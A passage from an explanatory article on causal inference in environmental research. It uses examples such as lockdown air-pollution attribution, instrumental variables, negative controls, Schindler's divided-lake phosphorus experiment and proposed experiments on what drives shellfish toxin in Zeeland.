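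All eight p-values were between 0.88 and 0.98. Agbehadji and Obagbuwa interpret them as showing no significant relationships and advise caution. But if the variables were unrelated, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eight independent tests would all give values of at least 0.88 only about once in 23 million tries. The table lists an "estimated effect", a "new effect" and a p-value, which is how DoWhy, a popular causal-inference package, reports its robustness checks. These checks alter the analysis, for instance by adding a random variable, and a high p-value means that the estimate hardly changed. The eight p-values probably come from such checks, in which case they don't test whether the effects are zero.

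### Lockdowns, shade and negative controls

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome's other causes. The COVID-19 lockdown in early 2020 cut traffic and industry in China for reasons unrelated to the weather. Comparing pollution before and after the lockdown would still be misleading, because it coincided with the Chinese New Year, when emissions always fall, and followed two years of clean-air policy. *Disentangling drivers of air pollutant and health risk changes* separates these influences by combining measurements with an atmospheric model and using machine learning to account for the weather.

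| Influence | Change in nitrogen dioxide | Change in ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese New Year | −26.7% | +23.3% |
| Lockdown | −11.6% | +21.0% |
| Clean-air policy, 2018–2020 | −15.7% | +4.9% |
| Weather | +7.8% | −0.9% |

The rise in ozone during the lockdown is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, who used causal forests and estimated that nitrogen dioxide had a negative effect on ozone in most areas. The two studies rely on different assumptions, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two analyses of the same records. But the lockdown changed many emissions at once, so its effect can't be attributed to nitrogen dioxide alone.

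When no single event is suitable, researchers sometimes look for an instrument. This is a variable Z that shifts the suspected cause D, affects the outcome Y only through D, and shares no causes with Y. The effect is then

$$\theta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,D)}$$

If a shift in Z raises the temperature by 2 °C and ozone by 6 micrograms, for example, each degree adds 3 micrograms. *Extreme heat exacerbates atmospheric ozone pollution* (Xia, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses an instrument along with methods that compare similar cases with and without extreme heat. Using several methods is sensible because each can fail in a different way. In Zeeland, opening a sluice would be a poor instrument for salinity because it would also change nutrients and currents, and so affect the toxin by other routes.

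A negative control can reveal confounding that an analysis has missed. The researcher repeats the analysis with a cause or an outcome for which the true effect must be zero. For example, sunshine in the five weeks after a shellfish sample is taken can't have affected the toxin in it. If later sunshine still predicts the toxin after the researcher accounts for earlier sunshine and the chosen confounders, the analysis probably hasn't removed the influence of the season. The researcher could instead keep the earlier sunshine and replace the toxin with a metal, which sunlight doesn't produce. If sunny weeks also seemed to raise the metal's concentration, the cause might be a seasonal change in the shellfish themselves.

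*Investigating the role of urban shade on ground-level ozone pollution in cities*, a study of two cities, matched shaded and sunny street sites by time of day, temperature and wind speed, and found less ozone in the shade. Nitrogen dioxide, which works somewhat like a negative control here, differed little between the sites. If shaded streets simply had different traffic, nitrogen dioxide would probably have differed too. The control is imperfect because sunlight breaks down nitrogen dioxide.

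### A lake divided in two

An experiment removes confounding because the researcher chooses who or what receives the suspected cause. In the 1960s, scientists disagreed about why so many lakes were turning green with algae. Sewage and farm runoff brought phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon into lakes together, so scientists couldn't tell from the nutrients' correlations with algae which one was responsible.

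In 1973, David Schindler's team at the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario stretched a curtain across the narrow middle of a small lake, Lake 226. They added nitrogen and carbon to both halves but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus developed a dense algal bloom, and the other half stayed much clearer.

Both halves had the same weather and history, so neither could easily explain the difference. The experiment showed that adding phosphorus could cause a bloom when nitrogen and carbon were already plentiful, and that adding nitrogen and carbon without extra phosphorus didn't cause one. This gave governments a strong reason to limit phosphorus in detergents and sewage. The experiment didn't rule out a role for nitrogen, because both halves received it, and results from one lake may not hold in every lake.

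### Testing the shellfish hypotheses

At one site, no analysis can separate the effect of sunrise from that of the date, because the date predicts sunrise exactly. In double machine learning, this makes the residual $\tilde D$ zero for every sample, so the formula divides zero by zero. Collecting more years of data from Zeeland wouldn't help.

Sunshine varies between years, so researchers could test whether a sunny May has more toxin than a dull one at the same water temperature. But the record contains only eight springs, and all the beds share one weather station. With eight yearly averages, a correlation would have to exceed 0.7 to be statistically significant. The most useful years would be those when sunshine and warm water didn't occur together, such as a sunny spring with cold water. High toxin in such springs would be evidence against temperature as the driver, and low toxin would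 be evidence against light.

Comparing data from different latitudes could separate the effect of day length from that of water temperature. Schoppema and colleagues note that laboratories have found the toxin in shellfish from several countries, including Greece, and suggest combining their data. In spring, days reach 14 hours about two and a half weeks earlier in Zeeland than in northern Greece, but the water warms earlier in Greece. The contamination season should therefore start earlier in Zeeland if a certain day length triggers it, and earlier in Greece if water above 15 °C does. The comparison wouldn't be decisive, since the shellfish and the toxin-producing organisms may differ between the two places.

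Experiments could separate the causes more cleanly. The table gives one for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight raises the toxin | Shade randomly chosen enclosures in the estuary | Shaded and unshaded shellfish contain equal toxin |
| Long days raise the toxin | Light some tanks for 16 hours a day and others for 10, with the same total light | Equal toxin under both |
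| Warm water raises the toxin | Keep tanks at 12, 17 and 22 °C under the same light | Equal toxin at all three temperatures |
| Low salinity raises the toxin | Vary the salt and keep nutrients the same | Equal toxin at each salinity |
| Upstream nutrients raise the toxin | Add nutrients and keep the salt the same | Equal toxin with and without them |

The enclosures should hold the surrounding water as well as the shellfish. If the toxin comes from algae or bacteria that drift in from elsewhere, shading only the shellfish would have no effect even if light mattered. Shade also cools the water, so the researchers would need to keep the shaded and unshaded enclosures at the same temperature. The unshaded enclosures should have clear covers, so that any difference isn't due to the covers themselves.

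In the day-length experiment, the lamps in the 10-hour tanks would have to be 1.6 times as bright to provide the same total light. The temperatures include one within the 15 to 20 °C range that earlier research linked to the toxin, one below it and one above it. French research found that water temperatures from at least three weeks earlier were informative, so each experiment should last at least five weeks.

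If warmer tanks did contain more toxin, this might be because the organism grew faster, or because the shellfish fed more or cleared the toxin more slowly. Researchers could test the last possibility by moving contaminated shellfish into clean water at different temperatures and measuring how quickly the toxin declines.

Equal results count against a hypothesis only if some of the shellfish become contaminated. Since nobody knows where the toxin comes from, the researchers would have to use unfiltered water from the estuary during the toxin season and hope that it contained the source. If half the unshaded enclosures became contaminated and shading cut that to a quarter, they would need about 58 enclosures of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the amount of toxin, rather than just its presence, could reduce that number.
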